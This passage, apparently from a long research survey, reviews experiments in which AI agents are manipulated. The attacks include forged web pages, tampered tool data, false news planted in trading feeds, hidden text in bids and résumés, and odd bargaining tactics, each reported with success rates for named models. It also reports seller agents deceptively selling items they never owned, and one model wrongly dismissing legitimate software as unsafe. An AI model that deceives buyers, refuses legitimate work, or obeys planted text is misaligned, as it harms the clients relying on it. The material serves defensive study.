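| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models, but unevenly. On Gemini 3 Flash, it reduced the success rate of hidden false facts from 18.2% to zero, but the success rate of three forged sources that cited one another rose slightly, from 65.9% to 68.2%. The prompt asked for several independent sources, and the forgeries appeared to supply them, which may explain why it did so little here. A useful check would have to establish whether the sources were independent, which is much harder than counting them.

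The last column shows the results when the models ran inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with its default settings slightly adapted for the test. Running inside OpenClaw reduced the overall rate for two models but raised it for Gemini 3 Flash, on which a single fake authority succeeded in 59.1% of cases, up from 27.3%. Because the same setup can protect one model and expose another, a provider would need to test the model and its software together.

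As with the self-checks on stock advice, a model that has accepted false evidence is a poor judge of the resulting answer. On consumer-technology questions, models gave their own successfully manipulated answers an average credibility of 0.61 out of 1. A separate model that didn't know about the attacks gave the same answers 0.30.

### Why one model passed one test and failed the other

Sonnet 4.6's results may contrast because agents trust their own tools more than they trust web pages. Developers encourage this, because an agent that relies on live data is less likely to invent figures or use outdated ones. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent's standing instructions were to call the market-data tool first. On the web, Sonnet 4.6 flagged some of the forged pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining sources.

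Experiments outside finance also show agents relying on false tool results. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), data-analysis agents running on a GPT model completed 92% to 99% of 118 tasks correctly when tool results were true. Tampering with those results lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. In a wider test of nine combinations of model and agent software, altered numbers lowered the success rate in all nine, and altered labels or table structures lowered it in eight. But the study did not put the same false claims on web pages, so it can't show that agents relied on them because they came from tools.

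Two results suggest that trust in the channel is not the whole explanation. The false headlines in Wu and colleagues' test came through the agent's own news tool, but they had almost no effect when the risk scores were true. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini resisted forged web pages on one subject and accepted them on another, although both came through web search. It endorsed only two of the 264 promotions in the main test, but when asked which OpenClaw add-on to install, it recommended a fictional one in all ten cases where three forged sources agreed. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely heavily on existing knowledge, which would help with familiar questions about index funds but not with new software.

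Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the fictional add-ons, but with normal search results it also gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions. In eight cases, it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. The researchers did not find this problem with the other software they checked. If the same problem affected obscure but legitimate funds, an agent could resist forged pages and still give poor advice.

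The two main tests differed in more than the channel. In the web test, Sonnet 4.6 could compare the forged search results with at least seven genuine ones, and it could decline to recommend an unfamiliar product. In the market data test, the tampered data was its only source of figures, and it had to choose from the tool's list of stocks. The web attack succeeded only if the agent recommended one particular product, whereas recommending any stock above the client's limit counted as a failure in the market data test, and the agent often did that even with true data. Access to contradicting evidence may therefore matter as much as the channel.

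An experiment could separate these explanations by giving an agent the same false claim about a fund, in the same words, either as a tool result or as a web page. In half of the trials, the other channel would supply the true figure. The client, the request and the measure of suitability would stay the same, and the agent would be free to recommend nothing. Trials with only true information would show how often the agent gives unsuitable advice without the false claim.

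If trust in the channel determines which claim a model follows, the model should follow a tool result over a web page, whichever of the two is false. If contradicting evidence determines it, a false claim should work through either channel when it appears alone, and much less often when the true figure is also present. The trials should include both famous companies and obscure funds, because a model's training data may show that Tesla is risky but contain nothing that contradicts a small fund's false rating. They should also use current models, since both studies predate GPT-6.

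## False news and corrupted feeds in automated trading

On 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 had lost an estimated $136 billion in market value. The fall was brief, and trading software that acted on a single unverified headline helped cause it.

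The hijackers needed an account that traders already trusted. An AI trading agent may also read posts from accounts that nobody has reason to trust, and it can place an order before a person sees those posts.

### An attacker who can only post

Wang and Saxena tested planted instructions and planted facts on a trading agent. Their attacker had only a public social-media account and could not take over a news agency's account or trade. The agent is about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini. It receives a stock's price, indicators computed from past prices, the trading account's cash and holdings, and a block of news, and it returns an order to buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares. The researchers chose a small, fast model because they expect retail traders to do the same. The price usually reflects the news by the time a slower system finishes reasoning.

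The data cover about 10,000 agent decisions on 15 US stocks, including Apple, Tesla and ExxonMobil. Planted text counted as successful if the agent's order changed in any way. The order never changed in 150 runs without planted text, so chance does not explain the results.

| Planted text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| **False information, overall** | **62%** |
| A specific false news event | 79% |
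| A fake panel of price indicators | 65% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| Vague claims about investors' mood | 51% |
| **Instructions, overall** | **14%** |
| False claims of authority | 23% |
| Orders to ignore earlier instructions | 17% |
| Attempts to get round the trading rules | 9% |
| Attempts to misuse tools | 7% |

False news fits the agent's task, whereas an order to ignore its rules conflicts with that task and gives it no reason to trade. But the measured gap between false news and instructions is probably somewhat too large. The agent had no tools, so instructions to misuse tools could not work as intended, and excluding them raises the success rate for instructions to 16%. The instructions were also simple and unrefined.

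In Wu and colleagues' test of stock recommendations, false headlines alone had almost no effect. The agent in that test had risk scores for ranking the stocks, whereas this trading agent had to decide whether to trade based on the day's prices and news.

### Which reports worked

Two false reports, both alleging a scandal involving a senior executive, changed the decision for all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. Removing either the official source or the words that marked the story as breaking news reduced the success rate of one report from 100% to zero, although the claim was the same. Describing the news as unconfirmed cut the rate by 60% to 80%.

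The agent seems to have judged these reports by how authoritative they sounded. But the fall to zero comes from one claim about one stock, tested five times with each wording, so it shows only that cues of authority can decide the outcome. Genuine breaking news contains the same cues. Wang and Saxena conclude that a filter that examines only the text can't reliably tell false reports from true ones, because the difference is whether the event happened.

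The false report succeeded every time on the three stocks tested, even with up to 240 extra headlines in the feed. Those headlines were about the wider economy, however, and none contradicted the report. The agent did check which company a story was about, and a false report that named a different company succeeded only 7% of the time.

Success also depended on what the agent had been planning to do. Fake indicator panels succeeded 91% of the time when it had been about to hold and 12% when it had been about to buy. Wang and Saxena argue that a fake panel can create a reason to trade but can't easily overturn a purchase that the real indicators support. But the example panel in their appendix is optimistic, so an agent already about to buy may have had no reason to change its decision. False reports of specific events succeeded in both situations, at rates of 69% and 100% respectively.

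A similar problem affects the results for agents that already owned the stock. They were going to sell anyway, and no planted text changed that, so the success rate of zero isn't evidence that they resisted the text.

Most changes went the way the attacker intended. In a separate test with 22 kinds of false event, 87% of the changed decisions matched the direction of the report. Most of the rest were planned purchases that the agent cancelled after reading bad news.

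### What the trades cost

To estimate the financial effect, the researchers replayed two months of prices for six stocks. The agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Each optimistic false report led it to commit about $16,000, or 80% of its buying power. If the stock then fell by 30%, the client would lose $4,800, almost half of her own money.

In the replay, though, a single false report made little difference to the final balance. A sustained campaign of optimistic reports left the client $1,309 better off on average than with an undisturbed agent, and more than half of that came from one stock, Micron. The campaign also deepened the account's largest fall by an average of 7.9 percentage points. A campaign of bad news cost the client $309 on average. The attacker controlled the trades, but whether they made money depended on the market. To profit, an attacker would need capital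 to trade ahead of the agent, which this study's attacker doesn't have.

The 62% figure has a narrower basis than the 10,000 decisions suggest. It comes from 3,750 trials that tested each of 25 texts with each of 15 stocks ten times. All the trials used market data from a single trading day, so they covered only 15 market situations. The broad definition of success also counts a cancelled purchase or a smaller order the same as a sale of everything the client owns.

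### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks.

| Model | All five attacks | False events | Investors' mood | Fake indicators | Apparent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

GPT-4o rejected the fake indicators, which conflicted with the real ones in its context, but it had nothing to check a false event against. GPT-5's overall rate was about the same, but it resisted false events better than GPT-4o did and fake indicators much worse.

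These tests may understate the risk, because the researchers put the false item at the end of the feed under a label that marked it as adversarial. When they moved it to the top and removed the label, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from zero to 46%. The same model never recommended the promoted product in Chen and colleagues' test with forged web pages. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 34% to 60%, while GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed at about 70%. These figures come from the 12 most effective texts and three stocks, so they are not averages for false news in general.

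Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested three more recent models. Each model managed 300 shares and saw recent prices and one headline. It couldn't look anything up, so the cautious response was to hold. The researchers used an invented report of an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. The oldest hoax was a fake press release in 2000 that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

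| False report | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented investigation, no source given | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press post, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly post, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

The percentages are the share of decisions that were to sell, and when the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Luna usually replied that the reports about the White House and the Pentagon needed confirmation, but it sold on an investigation report with no source. Naming a source therefore may not matter as much for newer models or other claims as it did in the GPT-4o-mini test.

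Gemini sold in 96% of decisions when the 2013 post referred to "the President", but in only 28% when it named Barack Obama. Most of its other replies to the version with his name mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini was apparently drawing on training data about the event, which would not help against a new hoax.

None of these tests includes the GPT-6 models that Robinhood demonstrated in its trading agents.

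### Teams of agents

Many trading systems divide work among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested whether this protects the systems, using three arrangements of agents, eight stocks, and one text for each kind of false information.

| Arrangement | Attack success rate | Measured against the team's own undisturbed decision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | – |
| A news analyst, then a risk evaluator, then a trader | 28% | 31% |
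| Three analysts, then an aggregator, then a trader | 9% | 10% |
| Three analysts who debate, then a trader | 74% | 84% |

The false story remained in at least one agent's output in every run. With an aggregator, the trader received a hedged summary that contrasted the story with the real indicators, and usually did nothing. In the debate, the analysts' agreement looked like confirmation, even though they had all read the same story. Three forged web pages that cite one another mislead an agent in much the same way.

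A team that uses the aggregator to hedge a false scandal would presumably hedge a true one too. This test could not measure that effect because it included no genuine breaking news and the undisturbed agent would have traded only one of the eight stocks. Hedging true news could be expensive for someone trading on it, but a client saving for a house over four years loses almost nothing if her agent waits a day for confirmation.

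Two other groups studied teams of agents, and their results partly conflict. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) replayed November 2021 and planted negative social-media posts about Apple, which made up 15% to 75% of the posts the system read. The month's return fell by up to 6.2 percentage points with a single GPT-4o-mini agent and by up to 4.4 points with three analysts and one coordinator. With coordinators designed to bring out disagreement, it fell by at most 1.3 points. The three designs ranked similarly with a small Qwen model. Posts that were randomly positive or negative did no harm. The test covered one stock in one month, and the researchers placed the posts directly in the feed.

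Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found no arrangement of AI agents that was safe in general. They tested trading in Bitcoin and four large technology stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026, a period too recent for the prices to be in the models' training data. When three GPT-4.1 analysts voted and false news reached one of them, an attacker succeeded 0.7% of the time when trying to make the team sell and 44% of the time when trying to make it buy. On about 45% of the days counted, at least one of the other analysts already favoured buying, so a single misled vote was enough for a majority.

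In the main test, fabricated articles made up 10% of the news and succeeded 19% to 22% of the time, while instructions planted in social-media posts succeeded 24% to 30% of the time. The difference is too small to show that instructions work better, but it suggests that the wide gap in Wang and Saxena's results depends on the agent and texts they used. Raising the share of fabricated articles to 80% increased the success rate for purchases only from 19% to 31%.

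Na and colleagues also measured how much money each changed decision gained or lost. An attacker with access to the final agent's input could change 97% of decisions, but the typical change made no difference to the value of a $100,000 account. The account could not bet on falling prices, so an order to sell had no effect when the account held nothing to sell.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

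*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker tampers with parts of an AI trading system, such as its news feed, its tools or its record of what it owns. One agent started with $5,000 and traded Nasdaq-100 stocks for a month. It returned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% when false stories replaced some of the news. Real news alone had made its trading much bolder, raising the largest share it put into one stock from 39% to 80%. A second agent, which followed fixed steps, returned 5.8% with false news. The researchers say its structure limited the damage, but they don't report its return with real news, so the size of the damage is unclear.

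In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to real Bitcoin news and used an AI trading agent's reactions to choose later changes. They also added text to the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only post news could not do. Over 60 days in 2023, the full method altered 16 of the agent's decisions (26.67%), compared with 14 without the added instructions. The agent's return fell only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%, and three weaker attacks raised it. Giving the agent a summary of past price patterns reduced the altered decisions to 11.

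Rizvani and colleagues attacked a trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's rating of news sentiment. They altered one day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text that a person would not notice. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, the attack lowered the system's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.7.

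| Study | What the attacker could change | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Public posts | Any change in the action or number of shares | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | News, and part of the agent's instructions | Any change in the action | 26.67% |
| Na and colleagues | A tenth of the news articles | A change to the attacker's chosen action | 19–22% |
| Yan and colleagues | News inside the system | One month's return | 11.6% fell to 5.3% |
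| Sua and colleagues | 15–75% of the social-media posts read | One month's return | Down by up to 6.2 points |
| Rizvani and colleagues | One day's headlines | Annual return | Down by up to 17.7 points |

These figures don't show which agent is safest or which attack is strongest. An agent that cuts an order from 100 shares to 30 counts as a success for Wang and Saxena but not for Liu and colleagues. Na and colleagues wouldn't count that cut or a switch from buying to holding, and they exclude days when the agent would have done what the attacker wanted anyway. The last three rows also depend on how prices moved. Even within Wang and Saxena's study, moving and relabelling the same text changed one model's rate from zero to 46%. A ranking would require testing the same agents on the same market days, with the same texts and definition of success.

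### Many agents, one post

One false post can reach every agent that reads the same feed. Human traders react to a rumour in different ways, and those who doubt it may buy from those who panic, but agents built on a few similar models might all sell at once. Wang and Saxena found that the same texts changed the decisions of models from three companies. But their main experiment tested only one agent at a time, and its trades did not affect prices, so the claim that false posts could move a market through such agents was an inference.

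Their other paper extends the inference with a simulation. The researchers first reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and none both records where news came from and requires a second source. Seven have released code, none of which enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes that can't place real orders, so a broker's product may well have limits they lack.

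Wang and Saxena then simulated one hour of trading in a single stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares, made one decision every four minutes, and sold as often as one of the three recent models had in the earlier tests. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. Almost all the agents received a false report of an investigation.

| Agents following DeepSeek's decisions | Runs in which the price fell by at least 5% |
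|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

With 400 agents, the price fell by nearly 10% and then recovered within minutes. The agents' clients lost about 5% of their holdings because the agents sold near the bottom. Someone who had bet on a fall before posting the report would have profited, although regulators already treat this as market manipulation.

Agents could also worsen a fall that no attacker had caused. When a large seller pushed the price down by 9.2%, 400 agents following DeepSeek's decisions deepened the fall to 17.3%. Agents following GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions made no difference, because Luna did not sell in response to price changes alone.

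US exchanges pause trading when a large stock moves too fast, but this pause never started after the false investigation report because the sales were spread over four minutes. Automatically freezing the agents' orders after a sharp fall worked much better, limiting the drop to 1.1%. Rules that sold a client's shares once she had lost 3% made matters far worse because each round of sales triggered the next, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

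The simulation uses measured model decisions but an assumed market. That market is thin, and selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. All the agents own the same stock, and nearly all receive the report at once. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still caused one in 97%.

It takes more agents to crash a deeper market. In a simulated market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash every time. The researchers note that this number is about 1% of the agentic accounts at Robinhood, but each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock, while Robinhood's figures imply an average of less than $2,000 in such an account. Together, the 1,500 agents would hold $45 million of one stock, almost a fifth of all the money Robinhood reported in these accounts in October. Whether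 agents could crash a real stock depends on how many of them own it and how closely together they sell, which none of these studies measured.

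## Steering purchases and the choice of supplier

A company that asks an agent to choose a supplier has more time than a stock trader, and its agent can compare the bids line by line. The result may still depend on a figure that one of the bidders supplied, such as the discount rate. Suppose supplier A charges $100,000 upfront and $20,000 a year for five years, while supplier B charges $150,000 upfront and $6,000 a year over the same period. The agent converts the yearly payments to present values and adds them to the upfront charge. At a discount rate of 5%, B is cheaper, at about $176,000 against $187,000. At 20%, A is cheaper, at about $160,000 against $168,000.

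Choosing B means paying $50,000 more now to save $14,000 a year later. At a discount rate of about 12.4%, those savings are worth $50,000 today. If the agent uses a higher rate, supplier A can win without cutting its price. A's bid could encourage this by presenting 20% as the standard rate for comparing such contracts. The table shows this false assumption and two others that would have the same result.

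| What the agent assumes | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's true figures: 5% and five years | $186,600 | $176,000 | B |
| A "standard" rate of 20% | $159,800 | $167,900 | A |
| A contract life of four years | $170,900 | $171,300 | A |
| A 10% chance that B delivers late, at a cost of $120,000 | $186,600 | $188,000 | A |

Each false assumption costs the company about $10,600 in present value. A spending cap wouldn't help, because both suppliers' prices are genuine in every row. The company knows its own discount rate and how long it needs the service, so an agent with those figures in its instructions could notice an assumption that conflicts with them. The false delivery risk would be harder to detect, because the company may know nothing about B's record.

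There appears to be no published test of a false discount rate planted in a bid. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on shopping, bargaining and price-setting.

### What sways a shopping agent

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to measure what affects an agent's choice. Each page showed eight Amazon listings for one kind of product, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product. They shuffled the positions, added labels at random, and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews to separate the effect of each. They asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick something that would suit a typical person.

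The researchers analysed the choices with a conditional logit model. It gives each product j a score, Uⱼ, and the probability that the agent picks that product is:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

The sum runs over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop adds 1.060 to the score, and the price contributes −1.623 times its natural logarithm. A seller whose product gets the label could therefore raise the price by 92% (a factor of exp(1.060 / 1.623), or 1.92), and the agent would pick it as often as before. The first four rows of the table start from a product that the agent picks 10% of the time.

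| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection with no change | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| With a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that an "Overall Pick" label offsets | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise that a move to the top row offsets | About 100% | About 100% | 17% |

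All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini the last two. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when they received a plain text list with no page layout. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller's advantage can disappear when a developer releases a new version.

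The shop controls the positions and the "Overall Pick" label, so an ordinary seller can't simply take them. A seller can more easily get a slightly higher rating, for instance through fake reviews. Labels claiming low stock had no significant effect on two of the models and made Gemini less likely to choose the product. Scarcity claims and countdown timers were far more effective in the DECEPTICON tests, where the whole website was built to push the agent towards one result, whereas agents in the mock shop could compare eight products side by side.

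Allouah and colleagues then had a second model act for one of the sellers. They gave it the page and the rivals' sales, and told it to rewrite the product's description once without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. In 75% of the combinations of product and model, the new description made no significant difference, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini. A seller could try many descriptions and keep the few that worked.

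The agents had no client preferences to follow, which probably made them easier to sway. When the researchers told them to ignore position and prioritise price, they became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, although some position bias remained. Written purchasing criteria would presumably also make a company's agent harder for sellers to sway.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes similar results from another test, ABxLab, in which prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts all shifted agents' choices by large and predictable amounts.

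### Fake awards and fast replies

Sellers can also talk to a client's agent directly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation built mainly at Microsoft, customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. Some businesses had descriptions designed to manipulate the customer's agent with fake awards, invented popularity, frightening claims about competitors, or planted instructions, either mild or strong.

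Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics, though strong instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and false claims of popularity also worked on the two open models.

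Replying quickly helped a business with every model, including those that resisted manipulation. Agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report that being first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (60% against 13%). GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some of the tests. The model that best resisted deception was therefore among the easiest to win over with a quick reply, which requires no false statement.

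Accepting the first offer does the client no harm if the others are no better. But in a related test, agents did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. Increasing the search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers. A formal tender prevents early acceptance if the company opens all the bids together after the deadline. An agent that orders office supplies by exchanging messages with sellers has no such protection unless its developer adds it.

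A follow-up from Microsoft, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), tested stranger claims on newer models. Two agents bargained over coffee beans that were worth $4 each to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so any price in between would benefit both. The researchers automatically generated about 30,000 bargaining tactics for the buyer, many of them absurd, such as citing an imaginary treaty that limits the price or claiming that a payment system can't go any higher. They counted it as a failure when the seller's agent accepted less than $4.

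| Seller's model | Share of negotiations that ended in a loss for the seller |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

In 1,000 negotiations without these tactics, GPT-5.1 never agreed to a loss-making deal. It also resisted familiar tactics, such as opening with an extreme offer. Huang and colleagues think the odd tactics worked because nothing similar appeared in the model's training. They mention a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.4.

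The low rates for the larger models understate how much such claims can lower a price. If a seller's agent settles for $4.10 a bean when it would otherwise have got $6, it has given up almost all its profit, but the researchers would not count this as a failure. The rates are also averages over all the tactics, and a real bargainer would reuse the ones that worked.

### Agents that bargain over supply contracts

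Large companies already use agents for purchasing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that other vendors' systems manage purchasing negotiations for Boeing and BP.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns to propose a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. Each side had a discount factor, δ, which applied to every extra round of waiting, so a deal in round n was worth:

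profit × δⁿ⁻¹

A deal reached in the third round keeps 81% of its value when δ is 0.9, but only 16% when δ is 0.4.

In the main test, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time. Before counting the cost of delay, they captured 95.4% of the surplus, the total profit available to the two sides. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers, and this delay cost 21% to 34% of the achievable surplus. The researchers treat the cost of delay as a stress test, since a round between two agents takes seconds and a real company would lose very little by waiting.

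The discount factors had a large effect on how the buyer and seller split the surplus. When GPT-5.2 bargained with GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67% of the surplus when it was the more patient side (a discount factor of 0.9 against 0.4) and about 26% when the seller was more patient. Across all nine models, the experiment explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. A company therefore couldn't use these figures to predict the outcome of a single negotiation.

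A supplier could gain from making the buyer's agent think that the buyer was in a hurry. No outsider did this in the study, because the researchers wrote both discount factors into both agents' instructions. A false figure might not hurt the buyer. When the buyer's true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned the buyer more on average when the researchers understated its patience. An outsider would have to test the same model first to know whether a false figure would help or hurt the buyer.

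Weaker models also made plain mistakes. The least capable model from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations on average, despite instructions not to. The rate was 0.6% for the middle models and zero for the best ones. Most of the mistakes came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models without step-by-step reasoning. Usually the buyer's agent had overestimated its revenue. An agent that makes this error unprompted would judge a supplier's inflated sales forecast poorly.

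### When the other side's agent makes the false claim

Sellers' agents can mislead buyers even if their owners have told them to be honest. In *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 100 agents traded second-hand goods taken from real eBay listings for 30 simulated days. The researchers then copied the market and put a different model in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. They compared what these agents promised with records of what the agents owned and its condition.

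All five models tested promised the same item to more than one buyer under ordinary instructions, which required honest listings. They made 71 such attempts under those instructions and 107 when the researchers gave them deadlines and targets for the number of deals. The researchers also told the agents to exploit other traders, and measured how often a tested seller completed a deal for an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than described.

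| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

The instruction to exploit others raised a seller's average earnings from $20 to $33 a week, mostly through sales of items it had never owned. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings, assuming that every inspection would reveal a problem and the buyer would refuse the item. On that assumption, the instruction raised earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18, so checking the goods would remove nearly all the benefit of lying about them. A company buying five years of service can't protect itself this way, because it can't inspect the service before it signs the contract.

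GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of these purchasing experiments. None of them includes a GPT-6 model.

### Comments that move prices

A rival may also want to steer the agent that sets a company's prices. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) simulated markets in which two or three firms each let an agent choose a price every round. One firm could edit the market information that a competitor's agent received by reformatting prices, reordering the firms or adding a general comment about the market, but it couldn't give the agent instructions.

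They measured the result with an index:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the firms' average profit, πᴺ is their profit under ordinary competition, and πᴹ is their profit if they set prices jointly as a monopoly. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly, and a negative value means the firms earn less than they would under competition. The table shows results for three commercial models in markets with two firms.

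| What the agent received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered information | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| A comment that demand was weakening | −1.88 | −1.95 | −0.41 |
| Prices written as words | 0.68 | −0.24 | 0.58 |
| Firms listed from cheapest to dearest | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

The comment had by far the clearest effect. Demand in the simulation never changed and the agents already had the figures that determined it, so the comment contained no useful information. In separate tests on three small open models, neutral sentences in the same place had much weaker effects. The main experiment also included nine open models, and the larger ones were not consistently harder to influence.

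It is less clear that the attacker would profit. In two-firm markets, the other firm's price moved 83% to 99% as much as the target's, so the price war lowered the attacker's own price too, and customers would have paid less. The index averages all the firms' profits, so it doesn't show which firm lost most. Lee and Park did not find anyone using the method in a real market. They suggest that an attacker might gain access through a company that formats price data or writes market commentary. Purchasing agents may well read such commentary too, and a false warning of shortages could rush them into a contract, but the study did not test buyers.

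### Bids and tenders

There appears to be no public case of planted text deciding a tender. The closest test may be in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, by Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, which covers instructions hidden in documents that citizens submit to public administrations. It is a proof of concept with four models, and it concerns instructions, so it doesn't show what effect a false claim about delivery risk would have. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) covers a similar situation, in which an applicant for funding writes the document that an AI system will judge. It proposes first converting applications to a standard form and scoring them for signs of injection.

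Some officials may already be using AI to evaluate bids without telling the bidders. An article in the National Law Review lists signs that could reveal this in American government contracting, such as text resembling a prompt in an evaluator's notes. According to the article, legal disputes are likely over whether the agency had authorised the AI and whether bidders had a right to know.

People have planted text in other documents that they expected AI to judge. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, reports that a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding instructions in a petition, in white text on a white background, telling the court's AI systems not to challenge it. Daily Jus' *Prompt Injection* (2026), apparently about the same case, describes the fine as the first formal sanction for prompt injection in live proceedings.

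Some job applicants hide text in their résumés to influence AI screening. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) presents cases based on hidden text in real résumés, including long lists of skills, copied job requirements and a professional certificate. The hidden certificate is an example of information injection, and a dishonest bidder could hide a safety certificate or a list of past clients in the same way.

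The known cases involve hidden text, which is easy to recognise as cheating once found. A visible paragraph about a "standard" discount rate would look like part of an ordinary bid, and the bidder could defend it as an opinion, so such a case might never become known.

### Persuasion, optimisation and deception

Much of what these experiments measured is ordinary selling. Supplier A may truthfully point out that it costs $50,000 less at the start. It may also arrange its bid so that an agent can easily find the strongest points, as companies have long done for search engines. Adapting content to AI systems that answer questions is called generative engine optimisation. A becomes deceptive when it calls 20% the standard rate although no such standard exists, or invents late deliveries by B. Hidden text is deceptive even if it is true, because it prevents the company's staff from seeing what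 their agent has read.

There is a reasonable case for leaving truthful optimisation alone. A clearer description helps an agent find the right product, and the seller's agent in the mock shop raised sales without inventing any features. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a shop with six sellers and a shopping agent that had biases like those in the experiments. Consumer surplus, measured as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned to exploit the biases. Sellers with better products had higher profit margins and spent more on their descriptions, so the most heavily promoted products tended to be the best.

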